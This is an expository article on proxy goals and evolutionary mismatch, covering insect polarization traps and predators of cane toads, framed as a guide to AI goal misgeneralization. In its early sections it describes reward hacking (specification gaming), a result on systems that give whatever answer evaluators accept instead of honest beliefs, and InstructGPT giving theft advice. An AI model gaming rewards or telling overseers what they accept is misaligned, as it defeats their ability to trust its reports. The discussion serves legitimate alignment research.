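# What evolutionary mismatch studies predict about proxy goals out of distribution

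## Proxy goals, evolutionary mismatch and what counts as harm

Thirst makes an animal look for water and drink. Natural selection favoured the drive because animals that dried out left no offspring, but a thirsty animal needs no idea of offspring to drink. In this example, surviving offspring is the *target*, the outcome that selection favoured. Drinking is a *proxy goal*, something the animal pursues that went along with the target under past conditions but is not the target. A sweet tooth works in much the same way. The tongue cannot measure energy directly, so the drive responds to sweetness as a *cue*, or perceivable sign, of energy. Sweetness was a good cue for most of human history, when the sweet things within reach were ripe fruit and honey, but a calorie-free sweetener tastes sweet without providing energy.

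Biologists have long studied how such drives work when an animal's surroundings change. Some fail badly, some fail partly and some keep working. AI researchers are interested in this question because developers also shape their systems by rewarding behaviour, and a trained system may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied what its developers wanted. If the failures in animals and people share features, those features might help predict when an AI system will go wrong, though researchers dispute how far the comparison holds.

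Two properties of a drive matter especially in new surroundings. The first is its *response curve* (biologists say reaction norm), which describes how strongly the animal responds at each intensity of the cue. An *open-ended response* keeps growing as the cue becomes stronger than any in past conditions. The second is *satiation*, the weakening of a drive once the animal has obtained enough of its object, as happens with thirst. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that bodily drives in general work as limits to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise, since too much or too little of most things in the body is lethal. This conceptual argument suits thirst and body temperature well, but applies less well to drives with no such bodily limit, such as curiosity.

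### Why selection favours proxies

An animal cannot perceive its own fitness (roughly, the number of surviving descendants it will leave) when it has to act. Births come long after mating, and a grandparent sees what happens to its grandchildren too late to learn much from it. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, though the odds vary with age and health. An animal that learned only from its descendants would have far too few of them to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels credit the economist Arthur Robson with this point.

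Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explored the problem by simulating a learning agent on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one unit of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and measured the fitness each function produced over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

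Many of the rules outperformed those that rewarded fitness alone. The best one penalized the agent 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for being hungry with its thirst quenched, so thirst itself carried a penalty of 0.04. Every rule that beat the best fitness-only rule penalized thirst. The range of useful thirst penalties was narrow, though. Some rules made quenched thirst so rewarding that the agent ate too little, so a proxy goal with the wrong weight can make an agent neglect the target even in familiar conditions.

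In a second experiment, food was inside closed boxes, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function still rewarded the agent for opening boxes during this first half, when the behavior would have looked something like play. The agent therefore already had the skill when food arrived.

Singh and colleagues searched the reward functions exhaustively, so their experiments show which rewards would work best for a simple learner, but not whether evolution would find them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulated rewards evolving as agents reproduced and died. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food, and rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful. If real selection works similarly, drives that mattered less for survival and reproduction will be less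 firmly fixed.

Samuelson and Swinkels arrive at proxies by algebra. Their agent meets an option, such as a chance to eat. Taking it leads to success (surviving long enough to reproduce) with probability p, refusing it leads to success with probability q, and the agent sees only noisy signals of the two. Write Δ for the true difference p − q, and δ for the agent's estimate of that difference. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating may carry a bonus of its own, y. The agent eats when y + δ > 0. Selection then favours the value of y at which

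E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

When the agent is undecided between eating and refusing, the two should in fact be equally good on average. If the agent reads its signals correctly, the best bonus is zero, and it should care only about success. If it misjudges the odds at that point, some bonus or penalty on eating itself will improve its choices. The bonus therefore corrects for what the agent misunderstands and need not match the value of the act. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a creature that likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship for its own sake.

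In one worked case, the agent knows p exactly, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, q is always 1/3, and the agent's signal about q is pure noise. The best bonus for eating is 1/3. By further calculation, this bonus raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52%. Now suppose q rises to 2/3, as it might if famines ended and skipping a meal became safer, while the agent's signals and bonus stay the same. With the old bonus, the agent now succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 67% for an agent that has no bonus or one that always refuses the food.

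### Many goals fit the same history

Selection acts only on what animals do in the situations they meet. Machine training likewise adjusts a system based only on its performance on the examples it gets. The conditions that shaped a drive or a learned goal are its *training range*, and anything outside them is *out of distribution*. Many different goals can lead to the same actions inside the training range, so we can't tell from those actions which goal produced them.

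*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. Alice prefers cheap flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes flying at night, so her preferences have weights of −1 on cost, −5 on stops and −3 on night flights. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her past choices. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce them perfectly, because Alice had always chosen a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. Using those weights, the assistant then books an expensive night flight, the worst available for her.

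A choice between two non-stop daytime flights at different prices would have exposed the error, because it is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the proxy goal and the target require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that even if training includes some distinguishing situations, a system that pursues the wrong goal still earns close to the best possible average reward when they are rare.

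Even perfect feedback does not guarantee that an AI system learns the intended goal rather than a proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who want a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things they cannot check. If the human evaluator is always right during training, an honest system may behave exactly like one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. Their theorem does not establish how likely the dishonest outcome is.

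How likely a learner is to adopt one goal over another depends on its biases, which are somewhat predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, and trained some of them to reach a second shape in a later stage. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects. Training had not settled which object an agent should go for, but a simple ranking of objects for each agent predicted its usual choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. Knowing an agent's training history therefore helps predict what it will do out of distribution, at least in mazes this simple.

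### Goal misgeneralization and plain incompetence

*Goal misgeneralization* means that an AI system acts competently out of distribution, but toward a proxy goal instead of the target. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Competence separates goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure, and Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which is an ordinary failure. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently steered around the obstacles and followed it. The agent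 finished with a score well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues include the contrast in their definition. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. They judge whether it is capable by whether a little extra tuning would bring the ability out, but they call this notion of capability provisional. Their definition does not require the system to have an inner representation of the other goal, or anything like a desire for it.

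The agent, whose training partner had always been right, could also observe the reward it was losing, but it kept following the anti-expert. *Corrective feedback* is a consequence of an error that the learner survives, notices and can connect to what it did. The agent survived its errors, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it connected the lost reward to following the anti-expert.

In *reward hacking*, another kind of failure, a system scores well on the reward that developers give it but fails at what they meant the reward to measure. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming. It exploits incorrect feedback, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when the feedback is correct, if that feedback is consistent with several goals. It can be hard to tell afterwards which of the two has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and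 harmless, gave detailed advice in response to a question about stealing from a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralization, if the model saw few harmful requests in training and answered this one informatively because it had learned to answer other questions that way. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one.

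### Evolutionary mismatch and how to test for it

The nearest biological counterpart to goal misgeneralization is *evolutionary mismatch*, which occurs when a trait that evolved in one environment does worse, by a stated measure, in a new one. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, divide every mismatch claim into four parts: a trait, its current environment, a reference environment in which it would do better, and a measure of doing better. Many mismatches don't involve goals. For example, researchers have linked the twentieth-century rise in autoimmune disorders to reduced contact with parasites and microbes. An *evolutionary trap* is a closer parallel to goal misgeneralization because it is a mismatch in which an animal prefers an option that is worse for it than other available options.

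It is easy to call a modern ailment a mismatch and much harder to show that it is one. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set three criteria for a claimed mismatch:

1. The condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one.
2. An identifiable feature of the environment, one that differs between the two, accounts for the condition.
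3. A molecular or physiological mechanism connects the change in environment to the condition.

Heart disease largely meets the first two. It is rare in societies that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, where people get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. People in industrial societies who are equally active have similarly low rates. The evidence is still limited because these societies are proxies for an ancestral environment that cannot be observed directly. Lea and colleagues caution that these societies are modern populations and that no human group has ever been perfectly matched to its environment.

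At the genetic level, they find only a handful of clear cases that meet the third criterion. One involves variants of the gene *APOL1* that are common in African populations because they protect against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. The same variants raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans.

Lea and colleagues wrote their criteria for diseases, but the criteria also apply to drives with little change. For a drive, the mechanism to identify is the cue the animal responds to and why that cue now misleads it. An experimenter can often test this directly by changing only the cue.

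*Developmental mismatch* arises within a single lifetime, as when a water flea uses resources to grow armour in response to chemical traces of predators, then lives in a pool without predators. Griffiths and Bourrat point out that this can happen even in the environment to which the species is adapted, because cues about the future are never perfectly reliable.

### Three yardsticks for harm

Whether a drive "does worse" depends on the measure, and three are common. Evolutionary biologists usually use genetic fitness. Welfare is how well life goes for the creature itself, including its health and how it feels. The third measure, a designer's intention, applies to anything somebody built, bred or trained, and is whether it does what that person wanted.

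A creature's choices are not a reliable guide to its welfare. Psychologists report that people routinely get less satisfaction from what they choose than their choices implied, and Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that evolution may have favoured this gap. Even a single standard of harm, such as health, can give mixed results. Lea and colleagues discuss a gene variant, found in Samoans, that is associated with a 1.3-fold higher risk of obesity and a 1.6-fold lower risk of type 2 diabetes.

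The same change in diet can count as harm by one standard and as a benefit by another. According to Griffiths and Bourrat, the balance of nutrients that gives the longest life differs from the balance that gives the most offspring. If an owner moves a dog from a diet that yields the most puppies to one that yields the longest life, the dog's fitness falls, but its welfare rises, provided that the extra years are good ones. The change serves the owner's intention if the owner wanted a companion, but not if the owner wanted puppies. Whether contraception counts as harm also depends on the standard used, which is partly why people disagree about what the fall in human births is an example of.

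*Harmful divergence* is the pursuit of a proxy goal that leaves the target worse off than a stated comparison, such as doing nothing. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on both the comparison and the measure used. The agent that followed the anti-expert did worse than an idle one, so its divergence was harmful compared with doing nothing. An agent that collected half of the available reward would have done worse than a well-trained agent but better than an idle one, so its divergence would be harmful only by the first comparison. For wild animals the natural measure is fitness, or something close to it such as eggs lost, and for AI systems it is usually the designer's intention. For people, fitness and welfare are both reasonable measures, and they often conflict. Each case below includes the measure used.

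## Water insects that lay eggs on asphalt and glass

Adult mayflies live briefly, and after mating a female has to find water for her eggs. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species of mayfly swarming and mating over a dry road one to five metres from a mountain creek near Budapest. The females then laid their eggs on the road. A single egg packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none survive on asphalt. The harm is lost fitness, measured in eggs, compared with laying in the creek. A female that lays on the road does no worse than one that does not lay at all, since neither leaves offspring.

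### How insects find water

Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and in direct sunlight the vibrations point in all such directions equally. A water surface reflects horizontal vibrations more strongly than the rest, so the light coming off it is partly *horizontally polarized*. The degree of polarization, d, measures how uneven the mixture is. If H is the intensity of the horizontally vibrating light and V the intensity of the light vibrating at right angles to it, then

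d = (H − V) / (H + V).

H is a little less than twice V at d = 30%, nine times V at 80%, and 199 times V at 99%. Light that comes back up through the water from a pale bottom dilutes the polarized reflection, so smooth, dark surfaces polarize light most.

Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, report that light reflected from natural water bodies has a degree of polarization of about 30 to 80%, and that light reflected from land has a lower one. Until recently, almost nothing in the landscape polarized light strongly except water and rarities such as tar pits. Asphalt, dark cars, glass buildings and solar panels now commonly reach 95 to 100%. Bernáth, Horváth and Meyer-Rochow (2012), in *Polarotaxis in egg-laying yellow fever mosquitoes Aedes (Stegomyia) aegypti is masked*, count more than 300 species that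 find water mainly by the polarized light it reflects.

Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on a road and counted the mayflies that landed on a 10-centimetre square in 30 seconds. Nearly all landed on shiny black plastic, which differed from the other materials in that the light it reflected was strongly horizontally polarized. Over 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. With another species, five counts gave 241 landings on shiny black plastic, 1 on matt black cloth and none on matt white cloth. Neither shine nor darkness alone was therefore enough to attract them, and the sheets did not differ in temperature. Some entomologists had earlier thought that roads served as landmarks for mating swarms, and others that wet roads shone like water, but neither idea explains why a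 mayfly would lay eggs on dry asphalt.

Adding a non-polarizing white grid to solar panels stops them from attracting aquatic insects, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) report in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*.

The adults often die as well, because many insects that reach a strong polarizer stay there until exhaustion or a predator kills them. *Pollution impacts on water bugs (Nepomorpha, Gerromorpha)* cites an estimate that 10 hectares of black plastic sheeting can kill a ton of aquatic insects in one summer day.

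### Flies and trays beside five rivers

Comparing a strong polarizer with a weak one shows which the insects prefer, but not how their response changes as polarization increases. To measure that, Robertson and colleagues placed rows of oil-filled trays 5, 10 and 50 metres from the banks of five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State. Each row had five trays, painted white, three shades of grey, and black, with d values of 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and 99%. The 28% and 51% trays resembled natural water, and the two darkest resembled artificial surfaces. The oil trapped insects that landed.

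The team visited each river three times in May and June 2012 and trapped for two hours each time, ending half an hour after sunset. They changed the order of the trays every 20 minutes so that position would not bias the counts. They caught 6,720 adult flies from 12 families, seven of which were common enough to analyse.

| Family | Flies caught | Response to polarization and distance |
|---|---|---|
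| Non-biting midges | 2,790 | Steepest rise of all, especially at 10 m |
| Long-legged flies | 992 | Shallowest rise; at 10 m, fewer at 99% than at 87% |
| Dance flies | 961 | Rise at all distances; more flies farther from the river |
| Biting midges | 633 | Rise at 5 m and 50 m; at 10 m, fewer at 99% than at 87% |
| Black flies | 567 | Rise whose steepness varied with distance |
| Humpbacked flies | 441 | Same rise at every distance |
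| Sand flies | 143 | Same rise at every distance |

Captures rose with polarization in all seven families, and the trays with artificial levels of polarization caught the most flies. If the flies had preferred the trays that looked most like a natural stream, captures would have peaked at one of the middle trays. For non-biting midges, captures rose more steeply at higher levels of polarization.

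At 10 metres, however, the 99% tray caught fewer biting midges and long-legged flies than the 87% tray did. Robertson and colleagues doubt that these insects have evolved to avoid the strongest polarizers, as evolution should eventually cause where artificial surfaces are common. An evolved aversion should appear at every distance, and the rivers ran through sparsely populated country. Chance may explain at least one of the two results, since a dip could have appeared in any of 21 combinations of family and distance, and the result for long-legged flies was borderline (P = 0.05).

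The experiment measured where flies landed but did not measure how many eggs they lost. Each row of trays also lay on a large black tarpaulin that attracted insects to the area, so the counts show which tray flies chose once nearby and can't tell us how many flies a road would draw away from a river. The limits of the natural range are uncertain too. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* gives 15 to 90% as typical for water, which would put the 87% tray inside the training range. The 99% tray is outside the range by either figure, and it caught the most flies across the seven families combined.

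### Why selection left the curve open

In a hypothetical example, two strains of fly differ in how polarization attracts them. In strain A, a surface's pull (R) equals its percentage polarization (d) at every level, so R = d. In strain B, the pull is the same up to 80% but then falls by four points for every further point of polarization, so R = 80 − 4(d − 80) above 80%. In both strains, a fly facing two surfaces chooses each with probability proportional to its pull.

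Before there are roads, a fly might face one pond at 40% and another at 70%. Both strains choose the second pond with probability 70/110, or 64%. The strains also choose identically between any other pair of natural surfaces, so they leave equally many offspring and selection favours neither.

Suppose a road at 99% lies beside a pond at 60%. For strain A the road has a pull of 99, so 62% of females lay their eggs on it and 38% lay in water. For strain B the road has a pull of only 4, so 6% lay on it and 94% lay in water. The road is a distinguishing situation, and no such situation occurred while selection was shaping the curve.

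Real flies mostly behaved like strain A, and selection within the natural range cannot explain why. Perhaps strain B needs extra machinery to weaken its response to a strong signal, which would have brought no benefit before there were roads. Stronger polarization may also have indicated better water. *Reflected polarization leads chironomids oviposition habitat selection* suggests that midges can use it to judge how much food the water holds for their larvae. Selection would then have favoured a response that rises between 30 and 80%, and the simplest way for that curve to continue is to keep rising. The agreement among seven families fits a shared bias of this kind, but the families are not seven independent cases, because all are flies and may have inherited the response from a common ancestor.

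Polarization also has a maximum, d = 100%. The response was open-ended in the sense that it usually kept growing up to that maximum. Other cues, such as an object's size, can exceed their natural range by much more.

### Supernormal stimuli and peak shift

A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen popularized the idea in the mid-twentieth century. In one of his examples, an oystercatcher tried to brood a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Robertson and colleagues classify artificial polarizers as supernormal stimuli, and some researchers classify processed food the same way.

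Learning experiments produce something similar. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres and gave no reward at a slightly longer one. When Hanson tested other wavelengths, the birds pecked most at about 540, which is further from the unrewarded wavelength than 550 is. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. The usual explanation is that reward creates an attraction to the rewarded stimulus, lack of reward creates an inhibition towards the unrewarded one, and both spread to similar stimuli. Suppose the attraction is 8 at 540, 10 at 550 and 8 at 560, and the inhibition, centred on 555, is 2, 6 and 6 at the same wavelengths. Subtracting gives 6, 4 and 2, so the response is strongest at 540, which the bird never saw in training.

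Dry land could have served as the unrewarded light for water insects. Flies that laid eggs on weakly polarizing surfaces left no offspring, so the strongest response should lie on the side away from land, toward high polarization. In a 2003 review of such experiments, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued that inherited and learned responses follow similar patterns. They also distinguished cues such as colour, where the response peaks and then falls, from cues that vary in intensity, such as loudness, where it often keeps growing well past the trained level. Most of the fly curves look more like responses to intensity, but it is hard to be sure because polarization cannot exceed 100%, and a peak near that limit would look much the same.

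### How traps arise

Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, developed a general account of evolutionary traps that draws on three mechanisms from Robertson and Hutto's (2006) *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*. First, a poor option can acquire stronger cues, as when asphalt polarizes light more than a river does. Second, an option can become worse while its cues stay the same, as when endangered bark beetles lay eggs in piles of timber that later go to a sawmill. Third, both changes can happen together, as when logging creates abrupt forest edges that attract certain birds, along with the mammals that raid their nests.

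Robertson and Hutto call a trap *severe* if animals prefer the worse option and an *equal-preference trap* if they like both equally. The 2013 account predicts that traps work best when they resemble a cue that was reliable in the past and disastrous to ignore. Polarized light meets both conditions. Its reliability also helps explain why many insects have no second test for water.

*Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) uses signal detection theory, which weighs false alarms against missed signals, to predict which animals fall for traps. A fly that needed more evidence of water before landing would land on fewer roads but would also pass over some real ponds. These flies have only about one to four days to mate and lay, so missing a pond could leave a female with no offspring, and before roads existed there were few false alarms to avoid.

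Some animals can learn to escape a trap, but a female fly gets no feedback in time to correct her mistake. Her eggs dry out after she has laid them, and she usually has no second chance to breed.

Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, reports that Robertson, Rehage and Sih surveyed 445 studies and found that 86% of severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction. The definition of a severe trap makes this figure less striking, because it requires animals to prefer the worse option. Few studies provide firm evidence of a trap. In their literature search for *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017) found that only 44 of 594 papers showed both that animals liked a poor option at least as much as a better one and that choosing it reduced their survival or reproduction.

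They could combine results from 27 of those papers. On average, the trap and the better option differed in survival or reproduction by 1.3 standard deviations. Traps that arose from stronger cues alone did significantly more damage than the other two kinds. Severe traps also did more damage on average than equal-preference traps, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the evidence for that difference is weaker.

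The traps that harm individuals most are not necessarily the most dangerous to a population. In the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012), traps created by degrading existing habitat are more likely to lead to extinction than new trap habitat added to a landscape. A road beside a clean river is added trap habitat. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues say it remains unclear whether artificial polarizers have reduced insect populations.

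### Whether several cues protect

An insect that relies on several cues can still be fooled, though it may be better protected than one that relies on a single cue. Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* recognise females by size, colour and texture, yet they tried to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which were larger than any female and had similar bumps around the base. Robertson and Blumstein describe males mobbing bottles while ignoring fertile females nearby. Green bottles did not attract them, so size and texture were not enough without the right colour. Brown bottles matched all three cues and exaggerated size. The attraction ended when the manufacturer removed the bumps.

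Mosquitoes provide a more controlled test. Bernáth, Horváth and colleagues (2008), in *Polarized light and oviposition site selection in the yellow fever mosquito*, found no evidence that polarized light attracted egg-laying females of this species, which locate water by chemical cues such as water vapour and the smell of other mosquitoes' eggs. When Bernáth and colleagues removed the chemical cues in the 2012 experiments, water-filled trays lit from below by horizontally polarized light received 94.2% more eggs than trays lit by unpolarized light. The preference disappeared when chemical cues were present. A mosquito that can smell a pond should therefore be less likely to choose a road. But every tray held water, so the experiments did not test whether a mosquito would reject a dry surface, and one that detected no chemical cues might still rely on polarization.

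Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, varied water and polarization separately. At 20 sites in western Mexico they set out four metal trays beside natural water. Two were painted green and polarized about 80% of the light they reflected, and two had a steel plate that polarized about 20%. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry. If these insects checked for water as well as polarization, they should have avoided the dry green tray.

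Neither the presence of water nor the type of surface clearly predicted visits across the 17 species that used the trays, and two of the four most common species showed no preference. One damselfly species tended to favor the green trays, wet or dry (P = 0.057), and regularly perched on the dry green tray, even though the dry trays averaged about 42 °C.

Many species at the sites never used the trays, and Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues conclude that most species are not attracted to such traps. The data are weak support for this, because the study counted 136 insects at small trays half a metre from real water, and species that stayed away may have preferred the real water. Only six were female, so the study provides little evidence about egg-laying. The one female seen laying eggs laid them in both trays that held water, including the weakly polarizing one. Insects from places with more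 cars, and so more artificial polarizers, did not clearly avoid the trays more than other insects did.

A second cue can add to the danger. The asphalt near Budapest had an open sky above it, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth prolonged their activity. Both features reinforced the false signal of water. Lamps have a similar effect at night, because night-flying insects steer by the moon and lamplight misleads them. Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, caught 75,992 aquatic insects in black and white trays under three types of lamp. Most of the families they analysed responded more to the unpolarized lamplight than to polarization.

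Street lamps on bridges draw insects up from the river. The road below polarizes the lamplight, which attracts the insects to lay their eggs on it. Researchers have also used lamps to protect the insects by placing them at the base of a bridge. These lamps keep the insects near the river, where they lay their eggs in water.

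## Predators that eat poisonous cane toads

Unlike a mayfly that lays her eggs on a road, a predator that bites a cane toad discovers its mistake within minutes, but it often dies before it can learn from it. Cane toads came to Queensland in 1935 to control insects in sugar cane. They failed to do so and have been spreading across tropical Australia since. A threatened toad releases poisons, mostly from glands behind its head, that act on the heart. Australia has no native toads, so most of its predators had no evolutionary history with these poisons.

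These predators had a long history of eating frogs, and toads give them much the same cues. The cues are ordinary, unlike the exaggerated one that mayflies respond to, but they now lead predators to dangerous prey. The measure of harm is how much less likely a predator is to survive if it eats the toad than if it leaves it alone.

Hagman, Phillips and Shine (2009), in *Fatal attraction*, studied death adders, which ambush prey and use their tails as a lure. After killing a frog, an adder waits for the frog's chemical defences to break down before eating it. Toad poison lasts longer, so waiting gives no protection. Toads also approached the lure more readily than native frogs, which largely ignored it. Half of the adders died after eating a toad.

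### One kind of prey, very different first meals

Planigales are mouse-sized marsupials that hunt on tropical floodplains. In *A native dasyurid predator (common planigale, Planigale maculata) rapidly learns to avoid*, Webb, Brown and colleagues (2008) found that 90% of inexperienced planigales attacked toads. Of those, 83% survived, because they either let the toad go or ate it snout first, which kept them away from the poison glands. After a single encounter, most survivors refused toads for up to 28 days. They also avoided harmless native frogs for up to nine days, but gradually learned to tell frogs from toads by smell.

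Red-cheeked dunnarts, another small marsupial, also learned quickly to avoid cane toads. In Webb, Pearson and Shine's *A small dasyurid predator (Sminthopsis virginiae) rapidly learns to avoid* (2011), every dunnart in a small sample attacked a toad at the first encounter and refused toads after one or two encounters. Only one looked poisoned, so a bad taste may be enough to teach avoidance. *Adjusting to a toxic invader* (Greenlees, Phillips and Shine, 2010) also found rapid learning in Australian marbled frogs.

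The evidence for fish is more mixed. In *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, Caller and Brown (2013) gave rainbowfish from toad-free waters a toad tadpole, which is also poisonous, for ten minutes a day. The fish attacked less over five days, but the drop was of borderline statistical significance (P = 0.068). Caller and Brown cite earlier laboratory work in which barramundi and several other species stopped attacking toad tadpoles after repeated exposure.

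Large lizards often die after attacking a cane toad. In *Behavioural responses of reptile predators to invasive cane toads in tropical Australia*, Pearson, Webb and colleagues (2013) caught 458 snakes and lizards ahead of the toads' advance and offered them live toads. Monitor lizards attacked in 74% of trials and died in 41%. All 11 Mitchell's water monitors attacked and ten died, although only four had eaten the toad. Some predators died soon after seizing a toad.

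The northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial, is also vulnerable. Quoll populations in Kakadu National Park crashed shortly after toads arrived, and several disappeared. Planigales, dunnarts, monitors and male quolls all attack toads readily, so a weaker drive to attack doesn't explain why the smallest of them cope best. The main difference is whether an animal survives its first attack and can learn from it.

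### When experience can correct a mistake

Greggor and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, set out to explain why animals that are able to learn often fail to escape a trap. For an animal that approaches something harmful, their account comes down to four conditions:

1. The animal notices the cue. Fathead minnows in cloudy water cannot see new predators well enough to learn about them.
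2. It survives the outcome.
3. The outcome follows soon enough. A frog that lays eggs in a pond has often left by the time the pond dries up.
4. It can tie the outcome to its choice. An animal that catches a disease from a companion may never connect the illness with the meeting.

Some animals need no such lesson, such as prey that flee an imported predator because it resembles a familiar one.

A planigale's first toad meets all four conditions. Many animals also learn unusually fast to associate nausea with a food they recently ate, because this protected their ancestors from deadly meals. A monitor lizard that bites an adult toad, however, often dies.

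Even when all four conditions hold, an animal may not learn. Greggor and colleagues point out that if a food has always varied in quality, an animal may attribute several bad meals to chance. Some species, possibly including blacksnakes, may also be unable to learn from a particular kind of harm.

### Blacksnakes and change by selection

Red-bellied blacksnakes feed mainly on frogs. Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, offered 24 of them a dead frog and a dead toad without its poison glands. All 24 ate the frog. Six of the 12 snakes from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none of the 12 from areas where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years did.

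The snakes from toad areas might have learned to avoid toads in the wild. To test this, Phillips and Shine hid toad poison in a dead mouse or lizard and fed it to 16 snakes from toad-free areas. The dose was 65% of the amount that kills half of snakes, enough to slow a snake by more than half for over a day. The snakes later ate the same kind of prey as readily as before.

This experiment was a hard test of learning because researchers had already offered each snake the same prey three times without poison, and taste aversions are strongest for new foods. The snakes also had no cue specific to toads. The experiment therefore does not show whether a blacksnake that survived poisoning by a real toad would avoid the next one.

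There is stronger evidence that selection changed the snakes' resistance to the poison. Snakes from areas with toads slowed down less after a standard dose, and resistance was greater where toads had been present longer. Repeated doses did not make individual snakes more resistant. Phillips and Shine conclude that the snakes adapted in fewer than 23 generations. They acknowledge that the snakes may have inherited an ability to learn from one bad meal instead of a dislike of toads.

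Caller and Brown found signs that selection can act on learning itself. They gave rainbowfish bitter pellets that none had met before, and fish from waters with toads ate fewer than fish from toad-free waters. They tested only 24 fish, and the two populations may differ for reasons unrelated to toads.

Selection works by killing animals that keep the old response, and a population may not recover. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) counted two species of giant monitor at 45 sites, some of which had had toads for up to 80 years. The yellow-spotted monitor collapsed when toads arrived and had not recovered at most of the sites. The lace monitor was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had other food.

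### Body size and resistance to the poison

Comparing species cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because species that survive their first toad also differ in other ways, most clearly in their resistance to the poison. In the trials by Pearson and colleagues, 12 of 21 slatey-grey snakes ate toads and none showed ill effects, so eating toads was not a mistake they needed to correct. All seven bluetongue skinks that ate toads died.

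Pearson and colleagues found that larger species were more likely to attack toads, but among the 28 species that attacked, body size explained only about 1% of the variation in how often the predators died. The researchers had matched each toad to the predator's size, so this result is weak evidence about encounters in the wild. A small predator can eat only small toads, which carry less poison, and an adult saltwater crocodile is so big that even a large toad is unlikely to harm it.

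A better test varies the first encounter with toads within a single species. Yellow-spotted monitors die after eating adult toads, but Macquarie University's *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads* describes 2016 field trials in which monitors first met small, young toads. These monitors fell ill but survived, and most then avoided toads.

### Quolls trained before release

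Researchers can also create the feedback artificially. In *taste-aversion training*, an animal eats a food that contains a nausea-inducing chemical and then avoids that food. In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) tried this on 62 young captive-raised quolls. They gave 31 quolls each a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, laced with thiabendazole, and left the other 31 untrained. A few days later they fitted all the quolls with radio collars and released them at five sites with wild toads.

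Before release, the team showed 34 of the quolls a small live toad. Five attacked, all of them male. Four were untrained, and the fifth, which had been trained, bit the toad and immediately let it go unharmed.

The researchers then estimated the probability that a released quoll would survive from one day to the next:

| Group | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 0.94 | 0.84 |
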